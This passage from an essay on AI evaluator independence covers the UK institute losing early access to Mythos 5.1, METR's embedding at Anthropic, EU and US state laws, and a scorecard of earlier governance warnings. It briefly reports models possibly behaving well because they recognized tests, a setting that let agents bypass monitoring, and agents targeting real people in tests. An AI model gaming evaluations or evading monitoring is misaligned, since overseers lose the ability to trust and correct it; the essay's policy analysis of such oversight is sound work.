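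A disagreement in October is clearer evidence of independence. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized they were being tested. Improved training is the explanation more flattering to a developer. If the models recognized the test, their good behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do elsewhere.

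### Losing and regaining access

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time the company had left the institute out. (If so, either Politico was wrong about Claude 3 or the claim covers only more recent testing.)

Most of the evidence suggests that the US government was responsible for this, although it looks like retaliation because it came a few weeks after the incident report. In June the US government had temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute wrote in a letter, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, that no organization outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. OpenAI, whose model also appeared in the incident report, still let the institute test Astra before its release.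 Some British officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at the US administration's request, according to a Financial Times story relayed by Minval Politika, but nobody had confirmed this and Anthropic declined to comment.

Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason given: "Because they're American companies". On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again get the most powerful models before release. He warned that anyone reliant on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).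 He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon as one of the models under test but didn't list them all (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

In Pfeffer and Salancik's terms, the developer's government shares the developer's discretion over the resource, which here is access to models. A gentler report on Mythos 5 probably wouldn't have saved the institute's access to Mythos 5.1, so this kind of dependence gives it little reason to flatter Anthropic, but it may give British officials a reason to avoid offending the White House. British officials have few alternatives because the companies that build the leading models are overwhelmingly based abroad. Researchers at the University of Oxford calculated that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%.

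In return for access, Britain's institute can offer developers testing informed by secret knowledge about weapons and cyber-attacks that private evaluators can't get. A favourable result from a government also influences customers. A small nonprofit that needed the same models would have less to bargain with, so the institute is an imperfect test of how dependence on access affects evaluators.

### Research money and staff

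The AI Security Institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research into keeping AI systems under control, whose backers include AI developers. New partners announced in February 2026 brought the fund's total to £27 million. Even if developers had supplied all of it, this would equal only 7.5% of the institute's £360 million, and the money pays for research projects, not for tests of the developers' models. Losing the developers' contributions is therefore unlikely to threaten the institute's survival, but researchers who receive the grants may be reluctant to criticize the companies that help fund them.

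Staff may have stronger personal ties to the laboratories. The institute employs people who used to work at OpenAI and Google, and The New York Times reports that many turned down pay packages worth millions. Except for senior leaders, they can earn at most £145,000 a year, about $195,000. Average stock pay at OpenAI is nearly eight times that. People who accept such a cut probably care less about money than most, which favours independence. But some call the job a government "tour of duty", and the laboratories are obvious places to work afterwards.

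Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and perhaps $900 billion by May 2026. A stake worth $100,000 at the start of 2023 would have grown to as much as $22.5 million, before any dilution by new shares. Hogarth gave up a large possible gain to remove the conflict, which is far stronger evidence of good faith than disclosing the stake would have been.

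Matt Clifford, formerly the prime minister's AI adviser, accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). ARIA doesn't test models, so the case isn't direct evidence about the institute's findings, but it shows that people who shape British AI policy can expect work at the companies that policy affects.

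### The American centre

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, will receive about $10 million in 2026. The British figure seems to cover several years, but even spread over five it would be $96 million a year, nearly ten times as much. CAISI also tests models under voluntary agreements. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

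CAISI's main source of pressure is the White House. The May agreements reversed the Trump administration's hands-off approach. A month later, the administration told CAISI to send its results through internal government channels instead of publishing them, according to Catenaa's *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that some officials thought an executive order had told a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing.

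There is no sign that developers asked for fewer public reports on their models, though they would seem to benefit. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week before. The administration cited security, and it may also have wanted more control over the companies. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* describes new rules under which developers need government approval for the partners who receive their most powerful hacking models, although officials call participation voluntary.

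The British and American cases suggest that public money protects an institute from developers' financial influence but exposes it to the politics of its own government. The public may find this political influence just as hard to check. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September groups from the left and the right asked the administration to release its AI security framework, which it had declined to make public.

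## Proposals to give evaluators pay and access that developers do not control

Changing who pays evaluators is only part of a remedy, because it does not secure their access to models. Britain's institute is publicly funded but lost access to a new model in September 2026, and METR takes no fees from developers but works inside Anthropic by invitation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view from 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by an international network of government institutes. It distinguishes authority over a test's design from control of the models, computing power and money the test needs. Evaluators who had authority only over the design never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small, but evaluators of frontier models face the same difficulty, since they can design any test they like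 but have no model to run it on.

Four questions are useful for judging a remedy. Who chooses the assessor, who pays, who can end the access, and who can block publication?

### Laws in Europe and the United States

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access by any suitable technical means, including to source code. It may do this when it can't tell from a developer's documents whether the developer is complying, or to investigate risks on a European scale. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's sales rate at the end of October, $81 billion a year, 3% is about $2.4 billion.

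The developer neither picks nor pays these experts. But Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to publish what they find, and nothing requires it to use this power often. For routine testing, the EU relies on a code of practice. As *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes, developers who sign it must ensure that qualified independent outsiders conduct evaluations, so the developers have to find those outsiders themselves.

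Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. From 2028, large frontier developers must undergo a yearly audit by someone "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The statute requires each developer to "annually retain a third party", so the developer chooses the auditor and would normally pay for the audit. An auditor that depends on a developer's fees isn't financially independent in the everyday sense, but the phrase may rule out only shares and other business ties, much as it does in accountancy. The law stops a developer from going without an auditor, but the developer can still replace one it dislikes.

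California passed two laws in September 2026. SB 813 lets evaluators apply to a state agency for designation as independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies licensed to check whether an AI system meets set criteria. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register by 2029. SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO, so it may keep out unqualified evaluators without giving qualified ones any access.

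Connecticut's pilot programme instead rewards companies that pass by letting them use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This gives them a reason to volunteer, but it also makes a lenient assessment worth money in court. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, would go further than any of these state laws by requiring assessments every six months from IVOs licensed by the Department of Commerce.

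### The developers' own pledges

The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker than the Illinois law because it is voluntary. UA.News lists its signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could choose, pay and dismiss its own assessor and still keep that promise. Kalkar and colleagues think this kind of self-regulation could devalue independent verification. Critics can at least cite the accord against Google, Meta and xAI, whose models METR has assessed much less often than those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

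Anthropic's agreement with METR has better terms than the accord requires, and METR seems to have got them by bargaining. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, says that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as talks went on. Evaluators with less bargaining power may get worse terms, as SecureBio has.

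Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". Anthropic's investment alone would average at least $200 million a year, while METR's donors committed about $71 million in six months, so the best-funded evaluator of frontier models could soon be one that a developer selected and pays.

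Accenture is free to work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, so it needn't depend on one client. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that to keep such evaluators independent, frontier companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on their findings. The condition about other business may be the hardest for Accenture to meet, because it earns money by helping firms adopt AI. The letter's minimum conditions still allow the developer to pay the evaluator an ordinary fee.

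### Agreed rights for embedded evaluators

Evaluators inside a company can find things that outsiders would miss. In a three-week trial at Anthropic in March 2026, a METR researcher found that changing one software setting let AI agents' activity bypass the company's monitoring entirely. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that evaluators and developers agree on rights before such work starts:

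- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees doing similar work, and the developer must give a reason for refusing anything else they request.
- They publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer can redact sensitive information, but not a finding because it is unfavourable.
- They can take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board or to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.
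- They disclose conflicts of interest, and may have to wait before taking a job at a developer they assessed or at one of its rivals.

These rights would make interference easier to see, but a developer could still let the agreement lapse. The paper also discusses an exit clause, which would let a developer block a report as long as the public learned that the assessment had happened. That might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but outsiders would lose the main benefit. OpenAI had similarly broad power to redact METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, covering any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work.

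American meat inspection solves the problem of access differently. A slaughterhouse can't operate unless a federal inspector is present, so a firm that keeps the inspector out has to stop work. An equivalent law for AI might forbid a company to train or use its most capable models without an evaluator on site. This would make developers depend on evaluators rather than the reverse, but a shortage of evaluators could then halt a developer that had done nothing wrong. None of the schemes described here goes that far.

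### A compulsory fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system in which developers pay for evaluation but don't control it. It would work as follows:

1. An oversight body decides which organizations qualify as IVOs, and for what kinds of work.
2. The law makes developers pay fees in advance into a common fund, on a sliding scale.
3. IVOs bid for an evaluation by submitting a plan that names the question, the model version, the tests and the information they need.
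4. A committee under the fund's administrator compares the technical quality of the bids, then their cost. If several IVOs qualify, it can rotate the work among them.
5. The fund pays for completed stages of the work, whatever the verdict.
6. The oversight body reviews some evaluations, including a random selection, and can withdraw an IVO's status.

A developer could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't pick a replacement. IVOs couldn't sell advice on fixing the problems they found. If a developer refused to hand over information, an arbitrator would make a binding decision.

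The weak point is how little the public would see. The developer and the oversight body would receive the full report, while the public would get a short statement of the evaluation's scope, result and limits, and anonymous findings pooled from many evaluations. METR can already publish more than that about Anthropic. A compulsory system could therefore secure an evaluator's pay and access and still give the public less information than a good voluntary agreement.

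### Reporting insufficient evidence

Kalkar and colleagues also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding, so that a developer can't pass by withholding information. METR has already published a similar finding, that Anthropic's report on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion.

Whether this discourages secrecy depends on what the finding costs the developer. Suppose a document has a probability $p$ of leading to an adverse finding, which would cost the developer $F$. Withholding it leads to a finding of insufficient evidence, which costs $I$. A developer concerned only with money will withhold the document if

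$$I < pF$$

If $p$ is 30% and $F$ is $100 million, disclosure is worthwhile for the developer only if insufficient evidence would cost it more than $30 million. A company that can release a model after an inconclusive report may face little more than a day of bad press. A law could increase the cost by delaying release until the developer supplies the evidence.

An evaluator that fears upsetting a client could also report insufficient evidence when it has seen enough to say that a safeguard fails. Kalkar and colleagues would require IVOs to support a finding of insufficient evidence and explain which parts they couldn't assess.

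### Legal protection for outside testers

Some testers evaluate models already on sale without the developer's invitation. They don't need the developer's money, but the developer can close their accounts or sue them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends safe harbours for third-party evaluators, meaning legal protection for testing in good faith. The American cybersecurity agency CISA gives organizations similar advice about people who look for flaws in their software. Some researchers want the protection to cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits. This matters because closing an account is quicker and cheaper than going to court.

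A developer's promise can't protect testers from claims by other people. When the British institute's tests led AI agents to target real people, for example, those people's interests were also at stake. A federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give licensed IVOs immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That would make it safer to publish an unwelcome finding, but it would also protect an IVO that carelessly approved a dangerous model. Protecting testers only against claims by the developer would give them much of the same benefit, and their liability to others would still give them a reason to be careful.

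### Who controls each scheme

| Scheme | Who chooses the assessor? | Who pays? | Who can end the access? | Who can block publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's powers | The Commission | The Commission | The developer, at the risk of a large fine | The Commission decides what to publish |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The developer | Normally the developer | The developer can change auditors but must have one | The duty to retain an auditor doesn't settle this |
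| California's IVO designation | The developer, if it wants an evaluation | Whoever commissions the work | The developer | Designation alone doesn't settle this |
| White House accord | The company | Presumably the company | The company | Depends on each agreement |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic | Nobody, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Terms still developing, with narrower rights than METR's |
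| Four evaluators at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI pays two of them | OpenAI | Varies; Apollo may have to leave out confidential evidence |
| Outside testers with legal protection | The testers | The testers or their funders | The developer, unless the protection covers accounts | Nobody, within the terms of the protection |
| Kalkar and colleagues' fund (proposed) | The fund's committee | Developers, through compulsory fees | An arbitrator settles disputes | The developer can't suppress findings, but the public gets a summary |

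The Gujarat reform assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool, re-checked their work unannounced and paid them for accuracy. These four parts are a useful benchmark. The proposed fund comes closest, with a central pool and a form of re-checking, but a committee would assign evaluators instead of a lottery, and good work would earn future assignments instead of higher pay. The Commission's powers take the choice of assessor and the payment away from the developer but include neither re-checks nor pay for accuracy. Donations to METR and to outside testers also replace the developer's fee, but they don't come from a common pool. The Illinois and California laws, the accord, the Accenture agreement and OpenAI's arrangement have none of the four parts, though METR and Apollo will both look at OpenAI's monitoring and might catch some of each other's mistakes.

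Re-checks would be hard to copy in AI because there are so few developers. If six developers each had one audit a year, repeating a fifth of the audits would mean about one repeat audit a year. Repeating a fifth of the tests within every audit would be better, and is closer to what the engineering colleges did with pollution readings. But a second team would then need the same access as the first.

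Paying for accuracy requires someone to know the right answer. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from forensic science, in which assessors receive simulated cases among their ordinary work and don't know which are which. For AI, some of the test models could contain planted flaws and others none, so that an evaluator would earn nothing extra by reporting flaws in every model. This could measure whether an evaluator detects a known kind of flaw, but not whether it is right that a new model is safe enough to release.

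### Scarce skills, trade secrets and loyalty

Few people can do this work, and many of them have worked for developers or share friends and professional circles with developers' staff. Kalkar and colleagues worry that such a group will also share ideas about which risks matter. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would leave even fewer evaluators, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* considers a ban on everyone with past ties to a developer impractical. The proposed fund would pay to train newcomers, but they might not be ready when the Illinois audits begin.

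Developers also have reason to fear leaks, since an evaluator may learn the secrets of several rivals. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models from METR for this reason, though it generally tries to share details when the need is great. The METR team must also keep its work secret from colleagues, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. These precautions are reasonable, but a developer that decides alone what counts as a secret can use secrecy to hide evidence of risk, and an outside arbitrator would reduce that danger.

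A common fund creates one more institution for developers to influence. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, is funded by an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million for six years, but the board still needs Meta to top it up. Compulsory fees would avoid that weakness, but developers could still lobby over the size of the fees, the evaluation standards and the people who run the fund. Capturing the fund would affect every evaluation it assigned. Kalkar and colleagues would keep companies and IVOs out of the fund's governance and have a public body approve its budget. It would also help if some evaluators kept other sources of money, so they could criticize the fund's choices without risking their income.

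Evaluators who spend months inside a company may come to trust its staff too readily. Nuclear regulators deal with this by rotating their inspectors, but each new inspector must learn the plant from scratch, and there are few AI evaluators to rotate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests having colleagues who work elsewhere review the embedded team's findings. At Anthropic, a rule bars METR's team from sharing its work with colleagues, which makes such a review difficult.

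## Which structural features were flagged early, and how the warnings fared

Remedies such as a common fund or rotating evaluators help only if they target the features that bend an organization's judgment. Critics have named many such features, some long before anything went wrong. Comparing their warnings with what happened later gives a rough check on which features matter.

### A rule for scoring warnings

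A warning counts if it meets three conditions:

- Its author wrote it before the event.
- It names a feature of the organization, such as staff who own shares.
- It says what that feature would lead to.

A warning about a structural feature comes true if the predicted change happens. This doesn't prove that the feature caused the change, so each such case still needs to be checked against the best rival explanation.

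Vague warnings should be counted separately because almost any later trouble would seem to confirm them. When OpenAI launched, the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015) relayed the philosopher Patrick Lin's remark that removing a financial incentive doesn't remove the potential for things to go wrong. He was right, but the remark would apply to any charity. *Avoiding AI catastrophe is ‘beyond corporate governance’* (Hinks, 2023) reported a Harvard expert's view that corporate governance can't handle catastrophic AI risk. That view names no particular structural feature, and the article appeared two weeks after Altman's return to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's 2017 disclosure of its ties to OpenAI staff doesn't count as an early warning either, because it contained no prediction.

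Whether a warning was early depends on which event it is compared with. A critic who wrote in 2025 that employees' shares threaten a company's mission gets no credit for predicting OpenAI's 2023 crisis, but may get some for predicting what Anthropic did in 2026.

### Warnings about the whole industry

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales gave a general account of how companies lose their social commitments, which they call amoral drift. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a Harvard Law Review chapter from spring 2025, summarizes the argument. A bidder offers to buy a listed company and run it more profitably by dropping its commitments. Each shareholder weighs the price against the harm, but feels responsible only to the extent that their own decision affects the outcome. If selling earns a shareholder $g$, preventing the harm is worth $h$ to them, and they have a probability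 $\pi$ of deciding the result, they sell when

$$g > \pi h$$

Suppose a shareholder would gain $1,000 by selling to a bidder and would pay $50,000 to prevent the harm from the takeover, but has only a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome. Refusing to sell is then worth an expected $5 to them, so they sell. Managers who foresee this drop the commitments first to keep bidders away. Managers may also wrongly believe that the law obliges them to maximize the share price.

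The chapter argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had guarded against this danger but overlooked a bigger one. They limited the power of ordinary shareholders but gave shares to employees and suppliers of computing power, whom the chapter called "superstakeholders". Besides voting or selling their shares, employees can walk out and suppliers can cut off computing power. The chapter predicted that both companies would probably still drift towards maximizing profit.

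It also identified a weakness in the rules for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company and some groups of large, long-standing stockholders can sue the trustees. Stockholders have a reason to sue trustees who damage profits, but little reason to sue those who approve a plan that is profitable and unsafe.

*Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2024, argued that investors and suppliers of computing power have so much leverage that only companies that maximize profit can stay at the frontier. It predicted that developers would discard their own safety policies once these became inconvenient. *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, traced the pressure to the cost of the next generation of models. It argued that a laboratory that needs around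 $100 billion must either look normal to traditional investors or already have a big technology company's money, and that Anthropic would inevitably face the same tension as OpenAI.

An anonymous series from 2023, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, examined smaller organizations. One post covered Conjecture, a London start-up that three founders set up in 2021 to research how to keep AI systems under control. It had raised about $10 million, mostly from commercial investors. Its founders held most of the votes, and its chief executive could overturn its policy on keeping dangerous research secret. The critics thought Conjecture would probably struggle to develop a product and then turn to building larger language models, adding to the race between developers. Conjecture called a draft of the post "a hit piece". The forecast meets all three conditions, but the count below excludes it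 because scoring it would require a record of the models Conjecture has trained since.

Redwood Research's leaders had close personal ties to staff at Open Philanthropy, its main funder. The same critics worried that these ties might stop the funder from judging Redwood's work impartially.

Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that the people who guard a company's mission may do too much, not only too little, as most critics expect. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 these directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licence. Several American states sold their Unilever investments, the two sides sued each other, and Unilever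 lost billions in market value. The directors' decision led to the opposite of what they wanted when Unilever overrode them in 2022 and gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to go on selling the ice cream permanently.

Fried and Reiter see OpenAI's 2023 crisis as a second case. The directors nearly destroyed the company, and some of the researchers reportedly most concerned about safety later left to start competitors. On this view, the power to overrule guardians can protect the mission as well as the investors, because guardians who know that others can remove them will choose their fights more carefully.

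### Nine features compared

The table matches each feature with the best early warning about it. Where nobody seems to have given a full warning, it lists the nearest thing to one.

| Feature | Who flagged it, and when | What happened | Strongest explanation other than drift | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares held by decision-makers | OpenAI, on its directors, 2019; *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, on staff and suppliers, 2025 | OpenAI's staff defeated a board without shares in 2023; Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in 2026 | OpenAI's staff feared its collapse; Anthropic's rivals had not agreed to stop | Partly true |
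| A need for capital that grows with each model | *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance*, 2024 | OpenAI removed its cap on profits in 2025 | Training cost far more than donors would pay | True in direction |
| Commitments the organization can rewrite alone | *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance*, 2024 | Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in 2026 | Rivals kept going and Washington turned against regulation | True |
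| A guardian body that others can overrule | Zach Stein-Perlman, on Anthropic's trust, 2024 | Nobody has overruled the trust, but the power to do so passed from investors to founders and employees | Anthropic may have wanted to protect the trust from outside investors | Not true so far |
| Access the assessed party can withdraw | The California report on frontier AI, 2025, without a prediction | METR's need for good relations affected its 2026 report; Britain's institute missed a new model | Nobody had run such an assessment before; the US government probably blocked the model | No full warning |
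| The assessed party's approval over publication | METR, on its confidentiality terms, 2024, without a prediction | In 2026 companies removed details that supported METR's claims | Companies have real secrets to protect | No full warning |
| Secrecy about funding | Nobody, as far as is known | Epoch did not name OpenAI as FrontierMath's sponsor until December 2024 | Epoch negotiated badly and was careless | No warning |
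| One dominant donor | A forum essay, March 2026 | Coefficient supplies about 96% of Epoch's listed gifts, with no known effect on its findings | Few other donors have funded this work | Too early |
| Family and career ties | Anonymous critics of Redwood, 2023 | Redwood's main funder gave it another $36 million in 2025 | The work may have deserved the money | Impossible to judge |

The clearest success was a warning about commitments that an organization can rewrite alone. The forum post appeared 19 months before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, and it identified both the feature and the result. But the forecast had no deadline and covered every developer, so it could hardly have failed. Companies revise their policies often, and few revisions make the policies more demanding for the company. A critic who had predicted that Anthropic would drop its pause commitment by the end of 2026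 would deserve much more credit.

The score for shares is lower because the warnings only partly matched the events. OpenAI's 2019 rules dealt with directors' shares, but employees with shares defeated the board in 2023. *Amoral Drift* explains that outcome well, but only in hindsight. Employees may also have sincerely disagreed with the board about risk. Fan and Nguyen note that the employees, in their letter, rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to consider safety. The chapter came before Anthropic's 2026 decision, but no public evidence shows that employees or suppliers pushed for it.

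None of the three features specific to evaluators received a full warning, probably because critics focused on developers, which are better known. Evaluators' contracts were also confidential, so outsiders could not object to terms they had not seen. Someone may have raised these dangers in a private email or an obscure forum thread, which would change the score.

### Warnings that missed

Early critics of OpenAI worried most about its openness. In *Should AI Be Open?*, Alexander (2015) feared that sharing AI freely would let the most careless people act first, which could be disastrous if AI improved very suddenly. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (April 2017), Hoffman added that OpenAI would make an arms race with DeepMind more likely and that publishing its research would create more rivals. A reader replied that insiders already considered OpenAI open in name only. Hoffman noticed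 that Open Philanthropy's grant had bought a seat on the board, but he didn't mention the need for capital or the possibility that staff would own shares. Two years later, OpenAI had investors and employees with equity.

Hoffman's prediction about the race is harder to dismiss, because developers now compete fiercely and OpenAI is central to that competition. But other readers pointed out in 2017 that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu had large AI research groups before OpenAI existed, and that DeepMind's victory over a Go champion had done more to stir up competition in Asia. Hoffman also suspected that OpenAI would make it harder for AI safety organizations to raise money in the long run. That looks wrong for the field as a whole, which raises far more now than then, although nobody knows what it would have raised without OpenAI.

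Critics have also put too much faith in legal control. The 2023 series called Conjecture's structure "notably worse" than OpenAI's because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. It urged funders to insist that Conjecture's governance at least match OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Later that year, OpenAI's employees defeated the nonprofit's board in five days. Like most people, the critics had looked at who held the votes and overlooked the employees' power to make the company stop working.

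The claim that only profit-maximizers stay at the frontier is too strong. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and both remain among the leading developers. These decisions may have protected profits in the long run, but if that makes a company a profit-maximizer, almost any decision by a surviving company would fit the claim.

*AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* was partly right about how developers would raise money. It correctly predicted roughly how much they would raise and that they would need to reassure investors. But it also predicted that OpenAI would go public while other laboratories relied on big technology companies. Anthropic did both, taking billions from those companies and then going public before OpenAI did.

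Fried and Reiter's account of Anthropic went out of date within six months. In May 2026 they described the investors' power to end the trust as a "kill switch" that would keep the trustees moderate, and they expected future companies with similar guardians to copy it. But Anthropic's October prospectus seems to give that power to the founders and employees acting together, so any caution by the trustees would now have a different cause.

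Some warnings are hard to score because people may have acted on them, and a successful warning can look the same in the record as a false alarm. In 2017, for example, Sutskever and Brockman warned about Musk's control. Musk never got the company he wanted, so nobody can say whether they were right.

### Changes that nobody seems to have predicted

The most important surprise was the alliance between OpenAI's employees and Microsoft. People had warned about greedy directors, careless researchers and an overbearing founder, but apparently not about a supplier that could offer all the staff new jobs over a weekend. Emerson's theory of power was 61 years old by then, and anyone who had used it to list what the board needed and who could withhold it would have seen the danger.

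Another surprise was that a government could cut off an evaluator's access to a model. Critics of voluntary testing had worried that a developer would shut out an institute that embarrassed it. When Britain's institute did not have access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the most likely cause was pressure from the US government, which owned neither the model nor any part of Anthropic.

Several developments went the opposite way from what critics feared. METR gained freedom to publish while it still depended on developers for access. The attorneys general of California and Delaware kept OpenAI's nonprofit in control in 2025. Epoch tightened its disclosure rules and still won more work from OpenAI. A fair count includes these cases, because recording only the bad outcomes would make the critics look far more accurate.

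### What so few cases can show

Anyone who lists risky features in late 2026 already knows which organizations got into trouble, so they can easily find an old warning that fits and forget the many others from the same year that didn't. The result also depends on the scoring date. Unilever and the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's settled their conflicts in private for about two decades, so a 2020 study would have counted the arrangement as a success.

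Famous failures also distort the sample. Fortune counts three companies that have ever given mission guardians power over investors, and says that one failed spectacularly and another melted down once. That count seems to leave out the many European companies that charitable foundations own or control. *Amoral Drift* reports that such companies have been fairly profitable and appear to benefit society, though researchers disagree about how well the structure lasts. Some evidence suggests that foundation directors should keep their distance from the company's managers, while other studies find that these companies do best when the directors think of themselves almost as owners. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, which the chapter suggests may be too short for that kind of attachment to form.

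The features also occur together. OpenAI and Anthropic both have employees with shares, an enormous need for capital, safety policies they can rewrite, and overseers whom insiders might defeat. If both companies loosen a commitment, any of these features could be the cause.

A small calculation shows how easily a feature can look guilty. Suppose that three out of six organizations drift, and that three of the six have some feature that has nothing to do with it. There are 20 ways to pick three organizations from six, so the feature will match the drifters perfectly one time in 20. Now suppose a researcher checks nine such features, each unrelated to the others. The chance that at least one of them matches perfectly is

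$$1 - 0.95^9 \approx 37\%$$

Real features are related to each other, which changes the figure but makes it even harder to tell which of them mattered.

Without a comparison group, even a correct prediction may be weak evidence about causes. If a developer whose staff own shares had a 90% chance of loosening a safety policy within two years, and one with the same rivals but staff on fixed salaries had a 70% chance, seeing the first loosen its policy would multiply the odds that shares matter by only about 1.3 (0.9 ÷ 0.7). Nobody knows the real percentages, because no frontier developer pays its staff only in cash.

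### The most informative contrasts

Comparisons within one organization are more useful than comparisons between a famous failure and everyone else because they hold more things constant. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but kept its limits on military use of Claude. It had made both commitments under the same founders and with largely the same investors. Equity alone can't explain the difference, since both commitments threatened the value of the company's shares, but a pause would have put far more of the business at risk. This suggests that the need for capital is more dangerous than equity, although the founders may also have thought that refusing the Pentagon would do more good than a unilateral pause.

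Epoch worked for OpenAI on two versions of the same benchmark. It hid OpenAI's sponsorship of the original FrontierMath but disclosed it for the harder set, Tier 4. The form of payment was the same both times. OpenAI's funding therefore did not have to be secret, and public criticism was probably enough to end the secrecy.

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements help separate the effects of fees from those of access, because Transluce takes no fee but works under restrictions much like Apollo's. The comparison is rough because Transluce and Apollo have different tasks, but it fits with METR's experience.

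Britain's institute provides a clearer test of retaliation. After its incident report, it lost early access to Anthropic's new model. Pressure from the American government explains this better than revenge does, because the institute regained access in October without withdrawing its findings. Revenge remains possible, because the institute lost access only to Anthropic's model and the report had made Anthropic look much worse than OpenAI.

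No frontier developer yet raises as much capital as its rivals while giving its backers no reason to prefer profit over safety, so the most instructive comparison isn't available. *Amoral Drift* describes one way to create such a company, through low-interest loans that turn into shares if the founders abandon the mission. The existing owners would then lose part of their stake. The chapter expresses doubt that enough investors would buy this debt, and the sums that frontier developers now raise make finding enough buyers even less likely than it was in 2025.
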